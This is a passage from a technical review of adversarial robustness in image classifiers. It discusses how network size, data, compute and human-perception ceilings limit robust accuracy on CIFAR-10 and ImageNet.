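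Several remedies keep most of the compute savings. The attack can start from a random point within the budget, adjust its step size during training, or start from alterations found in earlier epochs. Other methods add a penalty for abnormal network behaviour on the altered pictures. The fast methods on RobustBench show that attacks that use less compute can match the original recipe of Mądry and colleagues, but a fixed saving per update does not change the slope of the compute curve.

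### Networks can fit the attacked training pictures

Poor optimisation does not seem to be the main limit on robustness, because networks can learn to do well on attacked versions of their training pictures. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that large enough networks can reach almost 0% robust training error, although they converge much more slowly than in standard training. Even the ResNet-18 from the section on robust overfitting ended up withstanding attacks on 84% of its training pictures.

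The network that fitted its training pictures closely had a robust accuracy of only 43% on the test pictures. A ResNet-18 that Yamada and colleagues trained at 8/255 fitted less well, with a robust accuracy of 63.8% on its training pictures, but it reached 51.0% on the test pictures. With a fixed dataset, the main problem is therefore poor generalisation, not optimisation.

This argument is weaker for runs that use almost every picture only once, because high accuracy on repeated pictures does not show how well the optimiser works in those runs. Gradient scattering could be lowering these networks' accuracy by a few points, but it would explain the low return on compute only if it affected larger runs more than smaller ones. Liu and colleagues tested the gradual budget on only one network size per architecture, so their experiments do not show whether it does.

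## How much larger a robust model has to be

A network can be too small to be robust even with enough training images and a working optimiser. Several theorems imply that robustness requires a network many times larger than usual, and one implies a size that nobody could build. Experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that the required increase is smaller. These results are easier to reconcile if we distinguish fitting the training images robustly from staying robust on new images, because a network can have ample capacity for the first but too little for the second.

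### Small networks that collapse

Mądry and colleagues trained networks of increasing size on MNIST, with an attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest network had two convolutional layers with 2 and 4 filters and a layer of 64 units, for a total of roughly 13,000 parameters. Such small networks could classify digits accurately after standard training, but when trained against PGD they gave every picture the same label. No attack can change the output of a network that does this, but the network is useless as a classifier.

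Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, read robust accuracy off the published plot. Accuracy jumped from about 10%, the level of guessing, to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at 3 million. After the jump, halving the remaining error took fifteen times as many parameters.

Mądry and colleagues give a geometric explanation for why robust models need to be larger. A straight line that separates two groups of points may still cut through the squares around those points, which represent all the allowed alterations. Separating the squares takes a more complicated boundary, so the network must be large enough to represent one. They also found that larger networks had lower loss on attacked training images, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, so part of the benefit of size was a better fit to those images.

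### Very deep networks on ImageNet

*Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019) tested networks of different depths on ImageNet. The attack could change each colour value by up to 16/255, but it had to make the model predict one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing an error of any kind. The accuracies are therefore not comparable with the ImageNet results at 4/255.

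| Layers | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 152 | 62.1% | 42.2% |
| 200 | 63.5% | 43.8% |
| 338 | 65.4% | 44.6% |
| 518 | 66.7% | 46.2% |
| 638 | 67.2% | 46.7% |

Going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points of robust accuracy under adversarial training and 0.5 points of clean accuracy under standard training. Adversarial training therefore gained more from the extra compute here, the reverse of what Debenedetti and colleagues reported. The difference is smaller when measured as the share of errors removed. The deeper network removed 4.2% of the robust errors and 2.4% of the standard ones. If compute grows in proportion to depth, this gives exponents of about 0.05 and 0.03, though the second is based on a change of only half a point.

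Xie and Yuille suspect that a 152-layer network still underfits attacked pictures. Test accuracy alone can't confirm this, because a deeper network may also generalise better without fitting the training data more closely. Training a 152-layer network only on attacked pictures, instead of mixing in unaltered ones, raised robust accuracy by 18.3 points, about four times the gain from quadrupling the depth.

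### The law of robustness

Fitting n labels normally takes about n adjustable parameters, just as solving n equations takes n unknowns. Bubeck and Sellke proved that fitting them smoothly takes about n · d, where d is the number of values in each input. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the output can change per unit change in the input. For any model with p parameters that fits the training labels closely enough, they found

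L ≥ roughly √(nd/p)

leaving out logarithmic factors and a factor for the noise and the quality of the fit. With as many parameters as examples, L is at least about √d, or 55 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture. Bringing L down to about 1 takes nd parameters, which is 154 million for 50,000 photographs.

The theorem needs three assumptions. The model's output must change smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters can't be astronomically large. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function gives nearly the same output on almost all of them:

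P( |f(x) − average of f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp( −d·t² / (2cL²) )

Here c is a constant that depends on the distribution. High-dimensional Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres have this property, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions. The labels must also contain some noise, and the model must memorise part of it, fitting the training labels better than the noise would allow on new data.

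The idea of the proof is to count functions. Suppose the labels are +1 or −1 at random, and choose one function f before looking at the data. Because its outputs crowd around a single value, f can't be near +1 on a good share of inputs and near −1 on another. At least one of the two outputs has a probability of no more than about exp(−d/L²). Both labels occur often among the n examples, so the chance that f fits them all is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family of N functions has N chances, and some member is likely to fit only if

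log N ≥ nd/L²

A model with p bounded parameters behaves like a family whose log N is about p, again up to logarithmic factors. Substituting p for log N and solving for L gives the law.

Bubeck and Sellke also describe a model that nearly meets the bound. It places a smooth bump of height yᵢ on each training example xᵢ and adds the bumps up:

f(x) = Σ yᵢ · g(‖x − xᵢ‖)

where g is 1 at distance zero and 0 from distance 1 onwards. Specifying this function takes n(d + 1) numbers, namely the training examples and their labels. It fits every label smoothly, but outputs zero for any input far from all the training examples. A model can therefore have all the parameters the law requires and still be worthless on new pictures. Bubeck and Sellke call the link between training fit, smoothness and robust test error an open problem.

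### Ten billion parameters for ImageNet

To compare the law with experiments, Bubeck and Sellke replaced the number of pixels with an effective dimension, the number of independent ways in which the images vary. For MNIST they considered values from 15 to 150, for which the law predicts 1 to 10 million parameters. The networks of Mądry and colleagues became robust with between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. The match is rough, but an estimate of one parameter per training example would be further off, at tens of thousands.

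For ImageNet, they took 14 million pictures with about 200,000 values each and assumed an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude smaller than 200,000. They estimated that a robust model would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, while the robust ImageNet networks of the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹. They suggest that good robust models for ImageNet may not exist simply because nobody has trained one large enough, but they stress that the whole comparison is speculative.

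The estimate depends mostly on the effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke cite work that puts it at about 40 for ImageNet, which would give 560 million parameters, a size that robust networks had already reached. They doubt that such figures apply to their theorem, because tightly clustered pictures act in it as if they had more dimensions. The estimate also depends on the number of pictures, and falls to about a tenth with the 1.3-million-picture version of ImageNet that robust classifiers usually train on.

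Later networks became far more robust without meeting the requirement. The billion-parameter transformer from the AdvXL study reached 71.0% after training on up to 1.3 billion pictures. With the effective dimension that Bubeck and Sellke assumed, fitting that many pictures smoothly would require a model thousands of times larger. This result is consistent with the law, which applies only to models that have fitted the noise in their labels. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training earlier can avoid the requirement, and they cite the early stopping results of Rice and colleagues as support. Training on each picture only a few times may have a similar effect.

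### Extensions to classifiers and to new pictures

The Lipschitz constant is an awkward measure for a classifier. Multiplying all class scores by ten makes L ten times larger but changes no prediction. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, use the average distance S from an input to the nearest one that the classifier labels differently. They proved that a classifier whose training error is clearly below the lowest test error available to its family has

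S ≤ roughly √(p/(nd))

or about 1/√d if that is larger. With one parameter per example, the average input of length 1 would lie within about 0.02 of a decision boundary in the CIFAR-10 case. A distance that does not shrink with d again takes about nd parameters. The proof assumes isoperimetry and a finite family of classifiers. For networks with continuous weights, von Berg and colleagues proved a similar bound on the gap between class scores divided by the Lipschitz constant.

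Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 tested the relation between network size and stability, using standard training and networks up to 2,048 units wide that fitted at least 99% of the training images. The average distance from an image to the decision boundary grew with width and then levelled off. This supports a link between size and stability, but the fully connected CIFAR-10 networks had a clean accuracy of only about 50%, and none of the networks were adversarially trained. The average distance can also be large even when many images lie close to a boundary.

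Both versions of the law concern the fit to training data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the law to robustness on new data. Suppose label noise makes a squared error of at least 0.04 unavoidable on new inputs, and a model has reached a training error of 0.01 by memorising some of that noise. If an attack can shift the model's output by at most 0.05, its training error under attack is at most (√0.01 + 0.05)², or 0.0225, while its error under attack on new inputs is still at least 0.04. The smoother the model, the less an attack adds to its training error, and the more certain it is that robust training error understates robust test error.

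More and colleagues used such gaps to derive a lower bound on L that grows as n^(1/d) for any bounded distribution of inputs. On CIFAR-10 this factor is practically constant, since 50,000^(1/3072) is 1.004. Even with an effective dimension of 28, Prach and Lampert's estimate, it only rises from about 1.5 to 2.0 when the number of pictures goes from 50,000 to 300 million. For small-error models, the bound also depends on the size of the attack. In both cases, the bound is on L and not on the number of parameters a network needs, so it can't be used to predict the return on a larger network.

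### Exponentially large networks

*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proved separate results for fitting and generalising. It assumes two classes, with every point in one at least 2ε from every point in the other, which guarantees that a robust classifier exists for attacks smaller than ε. Earlier work had found that the classes in real image datasets are separated by much more than the usual attack budget.

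A network needs comparatively few parameters to fit its training data robustly. For attacks smaller than ε/2, about N · d parameters, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to classify all N training examples correctly under every allowed alteration. Li and colleagues' best lower bound is √(Nd), so fewer might be enough. Unlike Bubeck and Sellke, they do not show that Nd parameters are necessary.

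For new inputs, they proved that some problems require a robust network exponentially large in the input dimension d, even when a hyperplane separates the classes. Their construction, which is similar to Prach and Lampert's, gives arbitrary labels to points on a grid in d − 1 dimensions and encodes each label as a tiny shift in the last dimension. An adversary can erase that shift, so a robust classifier has to represent the label of every grid point.

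The proof then compares the size of the table with the network's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that networks of a given shape can label in every possible way. The VC dimension grows only polynomially with the number of parameters, while the table grows exponentially with d. If the network is too small to hold the table, more data doesn't help. Prach and Lampert's theorem instead describes a shortage of data that a larger network can't overcome.

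For images with 3,072 values and a separation of 16/255, the bound taken literally exceeds 10⁶⁰⁰ parameters. The best CIFAR-10 networks don't refute it, because their robust error is still about 26% and the main case of the proof applies only to robust errors below about 10%. But the theorem only proves that some hard problems exist, and the labels of photographs are not arbitrary.

Real pictures may also vary in far fewer than d ways. Li and colleagues proved that if they lie on a surface of dimension k, a network whose size is exponential in k, up to a factor of log d in the exponent, is large enough, and that some problems need a size exponential in k. For k = 28 and the same separation, their lower bound is only a few hundred parameters, if we ignore an unspecified constant. Their upper bound is above 10⁹⁹, even without the extra logarithmic factor and with an attack half as large as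 the margin allows. These bounds are consistent with nearly any network size on CIFAR-10, so their conjecture that limited capacity causes the low robust accuracy needs other evidence.

### Networks that already fit the training set

Prach and Lampert tested whether their 1-Lipschitz networks were too small to fit CIFAR-10 robustly. They switched off data augmentation, changed the loss to require wider margins, and trained for 3,000 epochs. A convolutional network and a plain fully connected one both fitted the training set robustly. The fully connected network had almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images even for changes of Euclidean length 1, seven times their usual budget.

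Both networks did much worse on the test pictures at every budget. Prach and Lampert found a similar gap when they kept only the 16 directions in which CIFAR-10 pictures vary most. Without augmentation, a 1-Lipschitz network reached 97% certified accuracy on the reduced training pictures, but such networks reach only 31% on the test set.

Prach and Lampert conclude that capacity is not the current bottleneck, but only for the amount of training data now available. The networks can robustly fit 50,000 images, but they might not be able to fit the whole distribution those images come from. With a few orders of magnitude more data, Prach and Lampert expect larger networks to help.

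Their qualification agrees with results from adding generated images to the training data. The loss of adversarially trained WideResNets then fell steadily as the networks grew, following a power law with an exponent of 0.24. Even then, adding parameters is not always the best use of compute, since a 79-million-parameter network beat an older one with 267 million at the same training budget.

Larger networks can also help on a fixed dataset that smaller ones already fit. Lee and Chung found far fewer robustly unlearnable training images for a WideResNet than for ResNet-18, so a large network may find robust features in images that a small one has to memorise.

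### More robustness from fewer parameters

The number of parameters is only a rough measure of capacity. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues adversarially trained more than 1,200 networks to see which design choices matter. They then built RobustResNets, a family of networks that are deeper and narrower than WideResNets, have fewer layers in the last of their three stages, and arrange the convolutions within each block differently. The table compares networks trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10 and evaluated with AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 8/255. In the table, one operation is a multiplication plus an addition, or two FLOPs.

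| Network | Parameters | Operations per picture | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.5 million | 5.2 billion | 51.66% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 38.8 billion | 52.80% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2 million | 5.1 billion | 54.42% |
| RobustResNet-A4 | 147 million | 39.4 billion | 56.29% |

The smallest RobustResNet is more robust than the largest WideResNet, with a fourteenth of the parameters and less than a seventh of the compute. A size requirement that depends only on the numbers of parameters, images and dimensions can't explain this. The law of robustness gives the minimum size for a model whose parameters are arranged in the best possible way, and these WideResNets were evidently far from that arrangement.

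Better design improved robust accuracy at a given compute much more than it increased the gain from adding compute. From the smallest network to the largest, compute per picture grows about 7.5-fold in both families, while robust accuracy rose by 1.1 points for the WideResNets and 1.9 for the RobustResNets. Those gains correspond to error exponents of 0.012 and 0.021, compared with 0.015 in the 320-run grid. All the networks in the table trained on the same 50,000 photographs, so the small gains from larger networks fit the evidence that data was the tighter limit.

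Where the extra layers go also matters. Huang and colleagues varied only the depth of each stage in 343 networks and found a rank correlation of 0.56 between depth and robust accuracy. For width, in 512 networks, the correlation was 0.22. Widening a network, the traditional choice in this field, was a less reliable way to make it robust than deepening it.

### Fewer features in each layer

A robust model might also need more room to keep its features from overlapping. A layer with 20 dimensions can represent 100 features, such as edges or textures, if it gives them directions that overlap slightly and only a few are active at once. Researchers call this superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that attacks exploit the overlaps. An attacker can change many unrelated features slightly, and the effects add up in the feature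 that matters.

Suppose a network represents 100 features as directions of length 1, spread evenly over 20 dimensions. The squared overlaps of any one direction with all 100, itself included, add up to 100/20 = 5. An attack of a given Euclidean length can then shift that feature's reading √5, or about 2.2, times as far as it could if every feature had its own dimension. The network can reduce the damage by ignoring readings below a threshold, but a large enough attack can still push them above it.

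Gorton and Lewis trained small models to squeeze 100 features through 20 units and reconstruct them. Models with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They also tested a real network, ResNet-18 on ImageNet, by training sparse autoencoders, which are meant to split a layer's activity into a few active features at a time. The autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. This evidence is indirect because nobody can yet measure or control superposition in a real network.

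If superposition lets a small network do the work of a larger one, a network that gives it up for robustness needs more units to represent the same features. But a robust network may have fewer features to store. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) repeated the small-model experiment with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, including two at which standard training kept all 100 features.

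The result partly follows from the set-up. The attack's length was about 1, a tenth of the average input's, while no weak feature could exceed 0.2, so the attack could swamp any weak feature. Xie and Yuille's ImageNet results suggest that real networks don't discard fragile information so completely. They took an adversarially trained network and used unaltered pictures to retune only its normalisation layers, which rescale each filter's output. Accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 62.3% to 73%, compared with 78.9% for standard training, so the filters still held much of the information a standard classifier uses.

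Neither superposition study varied the size of the network, so neither shows whether robustness grows more slowly with width than clean accuracy does.

### A constant factor or a lower exponent

The law of robustness would increase the compute adversarial training needs without changing the slope of its scaling curve. Suppose every network had to fit its training set of n pictures, which takes n parameters for a standard network and nd for a robust one. The compute for one pass over the data is proportional to parameters times pictures, which is n² for the standard network and d · n² for the robust one. In both cases, the number of pictures a budget can cover grows as the square root of compute. The robust network needs d times the compute at every scale, a constant factor like the ninefold compute for each training step.

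Under the scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues, a compute-optimal network at 10²¹ FLOPs has about one parameter for every ten pictures. A network that small, trained on each picture once, has little chance to memorise noise in the labels.

By contrast, the exponential bound of Li and colleagues would produce what looks like a floor under the robust error over any practical range of compute. A network that can hold only a small part of an arbitrary table does little better than guessing on the rest, so enlarging it hardly helps until it approaches the size of the table. This could account for part of the floor in the CIFAR-10 law, but not for the steady gains above it.

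Direct measurements of the exponent for network size conflict. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' fit for standard CIFAR-10 classifiers, doubling the network removes 31% of the reducible error due to its size. In the robust scaling law, also for CIFAR-10, doubling removes only 15% of the corresponding loss. But in Xie and Yuille's experiments with deep ImageNet networks, adversarial training gained slightly more from a larger network than standard training did. Their standard networks had almost stopped improving with depth by 152 layers, while the adversarially trained ones had not. Which kind of training gains more from a larger network may therefore depend on how close each is to its limit.

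## The ceiling on robust accuracy

More data, larger networks and better optimisation can only remove avoidable errors. Some errors may be unavoidable, because an attack within the usual perturbation budget can sometimes change a small picture of a horse so much that people take it for a dog. If attacks can do this to one test picture in ten, robust accuracy levels off near 90% regardless of compute. A ceiling near 90% would explain much of the slow progress of the best CIFAR-10 networks, but very little of the slow progress that Debenedetti and colleagues measured near 60%.

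### Two curves with the same exponent

Suppose two kinds of training both start at 70% accuracy, but one levels off at 90% and the other at 99.5%, the clean accuracy of the best standard CIFAR-10 model. As in the CIFAR-10 scaling law, ten times the compute closes 24% of the gap between each one's current accuracy and its limit.

| Compute | Accuracy with a 90% ceiling | Accuracy with a 99.5% ceiling |
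| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 10 | 74.7% | 77.0% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 82.3% |
| 1,000 | 81.1% | 86.4% |
| 10,000 | 83.2% | 89.5% |
| 1 million | 86.0% | 93.6% |

The second curve reaches 85% with about 430 times the starting compute, while the first needs about 140,000 times. Fitting a power law without a floor to the total error would also give different exponents. The second curve's exponent stays at about 0.11, while the first curve's falls from 0.07 over the first tenfold increase in compute to 0.05 over the fourth, although compute removes avoidable errors equally fast in both cases.

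The distortion is much smaller when robust accuracy is far below the ceiling. In the 320-run grid, subtracting 10 points of unavoidable error from both ends of the fitted curve raises the error exponent from 0.015 to just 0.019, so the low return in that study needs another explanation.

### Pictures that people misread

Bartoldson and colleagues ran a small human study to test whether the ceiling in their scaling law was real. They used the 2,629 test pictures on which AutoAttack had fooled their network with 73.71% robust accuracy. Three members of the team classified the attacked version of each picture at their own pace and marked their confidence as low or high. They also classified the unaltered versions. GPT-4 also classified the attacked pictures.

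On average, the three people correctly classified about 64% of the attacked pictures that had fooled the network, compared with 44% for GPT-4. The team estimated human accuracy on the whole test set at 90.46%, assuming that people would also get the other 7,371 pictures right, which the network had classified correctly despite the attack.

The team counted an attacked picture as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or one judge gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, most judges made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had added recognisable features of another class. The rest showed no clear object of the labelled class.

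Removing the invalid pictures from the test raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% (7,371 out of 9,273) and the estimate for people to 96.46%. Invalid pictures therefore account for about 28% of the network's errors, and on valid pictures the network is still 17 percentage points behind people.

Invalid pictures may also get into training. The team shows a horse that the weaker, ten-step training attack turned into something between a horse and a dog. A network that trains on such a picture learns to call a dog-like image a horse. The team did not count how often this happens.

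### How firm the 90% figure is

Three judges is a very small sample, and all three belonged to the team that had predicted the ceiling. The team put some of the pictures in a public online quiz so that others could add to the estimate, but no later study appears to have repeated the experiment.

The people also misclassified some of the unaltered pictures. Their accuracy under attack was 25% lower than on the clean versions, which puts their clean accuracy between 85% and 89%, depending on whether the 25% is relative or in percentage points. So of the 9.5 points between the human estimate and 100%, 3 to 4 come from pictures that people misread without any attack. Standard networks classify nearly all clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, so a network's ceiling could be a few points above the human one.

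Two other features of the design make 90.46% too high as an estimate of human robustness. Nobody checked whether people can recognize the 7,371 pictures that the network got right, which the attack may also have altered. AutoAttack also searched for alterations that fool a network, and alterations designed to fool people might do so more often. Bartoldson and colleagues warn that the figure does not represent how people would perform under a direct attack.

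The number of invalid pictures also depends on the network under attack. The team cites earlier work on ImageNet, which found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on standard ones. Researchers therefore can't delete the same 727 pictures from every test, and a better network might produce more invalid ones. Given the uncertainties in both directions, the close match between the human estimate and the scaling law's asymptote is weak evidence that either is correct.

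Later evidence on how people see attacked pictures is informal or concerns other kinds of attack. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes showing an audience two successfully attacked pictures and a short list of classes. Like the model, most of the audience took an altered house for a road and an altered sea for a mountain. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, six people stayed above 93% accuracy on pictures covered by geometric masks, even at the hardest setting. Their higher accuracy may be due to both the type of alteration and the task, which used ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

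### Does robustness conflict with clean accuracy?

Another argument for a ceiling is that the features that make a classifier accurate can also make it fragile. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gave a small example with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. The first feature of each input equals y 95% of the time. Each of the d other features is η · y plus random noise with standard deviation 1.

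With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless. But averaging all 10,000 shrinks the noise to 0.01, and the sign of the average gives the right class more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can shift the average to the wrong side of zero. The same change hardly affects the first feature, whose size is 1.

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has to use the weak features. The first feature is wrong in 5% of cases, and the classifier can afford to be wrong in only 1%, so it must follow the weak features in at least four fifths of the cases where the two disagree. Under attack, an input whose first feature is right looks exactly like one of those cases from the other class. The classifier again follows the weak features at least four times in five, this time to the wrong answer. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95 ×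 0.2, or 19%. In general,

robust accuracy ≤ 19 · (1 − clean accuracy)

so a clean accuracy of 96% allows at most 76% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the first feature gets 95% on both, and no classifier can be more robust than that. More data does not help, because even a learner that knew the distribution exactly would face the same choice.

Tsipras and colleagues also ran experiments in which adversarial training on few images sometimes improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. With more images, the benefit disappeared and clean accuracy fell below that of standard training.

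Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, found that the remaining penalty shrinks with more data. On CIFAR-10, the gap in clean error between adversarial and standard training narrowed as the training set gained labelled images. The two results are compatible if the penalty first appears and later fades.

They also showed how correct training examples can raise clean error when data is scarce. Suppose the true answer equals the first of two features, so the correct weights are 1 and 0. A learner that always picks the smallest weights that fit its data sets both to 0 before it sees any examples. After one correctly labelled example in which both features equal 1, it sets both weights to 0.5. The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second is further away. If the second feature has more than three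 times the variance of the first, the average squared error on new inputs rises. Enough further examples would determine both weights and remove the added error.

In this account, the conflict comes from limited data and how the learner generalises from it. Carmon and colleagues' results support this: 500,000 extra images raised both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Better regularisation can also improve both. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) added dropout, which switches off random units during training, to one TRADES setting on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy rose from 48.58% to 52.32% and clean accuracy from 84.46% to 84.69%. With the plain min-max loss, however, dropout raised only clean accuracy.

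The loss of clean accuracy explains little of the remaining robust error. The network with 73.71% robust accuracy classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, so about 20 of its 26 points of robust error come from images it misclassifies only when they are attacked.

### Do the classes overlap?

Raghunathan and colleagues argue that the conflict between accuracy and robustness cannot be fundamental, because people are both accurate and robust. The alterations are meant to be imperceptible, so a person should give the same answer before and after. Prach and Lampert make the same observation and attribute the conflict to a shortage of data. The argument is weaker for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, because people misread some of the altered pictures. Tsipras and colleagues add that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because people ignore the fragile features that networks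 use.

A ceiling could also arise because some pictures are ambiguous. The lowest error any classifier can reach on such data is called the Bayes error. Zhang and Sun (2024) point out in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* that requiring robustness increases this error, because each picture then stands for a whole neighbourhood of altered pictures, which spreads the classes out and makes them overlap more. They calculate that certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 67.49%.

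That bound looks too low, because the best adversarially trained networks exceed 70% under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. AutoAttack can overstate robustness, so this does not strictly refute the bound, but the overstatement would have to be large for the bound to hold. Zhang and Sun compare the bound with a certified accuracy of 62.84%, but that figure apparently comes from a smaller budget, since certified training does much worse at 8/255.

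Human disagreement is an unreliable measure of the Bayes error. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) notes that human annotators gave uncertain labels to more than a third of CIFAR-10 pictures. But the best standard networks match 99.5% of the official labels in the test set, so most of the pictures with uncertain labels contain enough information to recover the official one.

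Yang and colleagues measured that every test picture in CIFAR-10 is at least 0.220 away from every training picture of another class, about seven times the usual budget of 0.031. They proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are more than twice the budget apart. This classifier assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible picture. The theorem doesn't apply to the example of Tsipras and colleagues because noise in its features makes the two classes overlap.

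However, the measured distance is a weak form of separation. It depends only on the colour value that differs most, so 0.220 means that at least one of the 3,072 values differs by 56 or more on the scale from 0 to 255. Two very similar pictures could easily meet that condition. Constructing the theorem's classifier also requires knowing every picture that could belong to each class, but Yang and colleagues measured only the pictures in the dataset. Their result shows that the benchmark data don't rule out perfect robustness, but it doesn't show how to train a classifier that achieves it.

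It also shows that the human ceiling is not a mathematical limit. Suppose an attack changes a test picture of a horse by up to 8 in each pixel value, and people now see a dog. The altered picture still differs from every training picture of a dog by at least 48 in at least one pixel value. A classifier with enough knowledge of real pictures could in principle work out that the picture started as a horse. It would then score higher than people on the benchmark, even though most people would call its answer wrong.

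### How much of image space a class fills

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation for adversarial examples. For each class, they study the set of all inputs to which a network gives that class a probability above 90%, and call this set the network's perceptual manifold. To sample it, they start from random noise and adjust the noise step by step until the network passes 90%. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples fill with the participation ratio,

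(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one principal direction. If the variance is equal in k directions and zero in the others, the ratio is k.

The inputs that a standard CIFAR-10 network classifies confidently fill about 3,060 of the 3,072 input dimensions, while real pictures of one class fill about 10 by the same measure. A second measure, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gives at least 500 dimensions for the confidently classified inputs and about 20 for the real pictures.

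A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to nearly every point. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with an ellipsoid of d dimensions placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid contains the term

(D − d) / 6

so each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds a sixth. In their simulation, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one that extends in all 3,072 dimensions. Even 50 is far beyond the reach of an attack, because changing every value by 8/255 covers a squared distance of only 3. The ellipsoid shows why high dimension brings a class closer, but it does not show that an ordinary attack would succeed.

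Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, robust accuracy rose as the dimension fell. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy had between about 1,400 and 3,000 dimensions per class, and the most robust networks averaged about 250. Most samples looked like noise to people. The exceptions came from low-dimensional classes in the more robust networks. For example, the horse, dog and deer classes had 80 to 140 dimensions in a network with 71.07% robust accuracy. The trend also held on ImageNet, where a standard network filled more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions.

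The best networks have cut the participation ratio about twelvefold compared with a standard network. If robustness requires classes as compact as those of real pictures, they would have to cut it by another factor of about 25. Salvatore and colleagues did not measure how the ratio changes with training compute, so we cannot predict from their results how much compute this would take. Their results also do not imply a ceiling, since the ratio might continue to fall.

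The correlation cannot show that lower dimension causes robustness. The 18 networks differ in size, data and training method, and adversarial training may independently lower dimension and increase robustness. None of the networks was trained to have lower-dimensional classes. A direct test would do this and check whether the networks become more robust.

The 90% threshold makes the comparison harder to interpret. Standard networks often give correct answers a probability of 95% or more, whereas robust ones typically give 60% to 70%. The sampled set therefore includes ordinary photographs for a standard network but mostly excludes them for a robust one. This stricter selection could account for some of the drop in dimension. The sampling also failed for two network-class combinations, including one for the 73.71% network.

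Greater robustness also does not reliably bring a network's classes closer to human ones. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two networks' classes. They agreed with one another 81.3% of the time, while 17 other robust networks agreed with them only 67.3% of the time. The more robust of those 17 did not agree with people significantly more often.

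The networks' mistakes on these pictures do not lower their robust accuracy, because the pictures were not slightly altered photographs. Adversarial training only constrains a network's answers near its training pictures, while the perceptual manifold covers all of image space. A network could therefore become more robust near real photographs and still give confident, wrong answers to pictures far from them.
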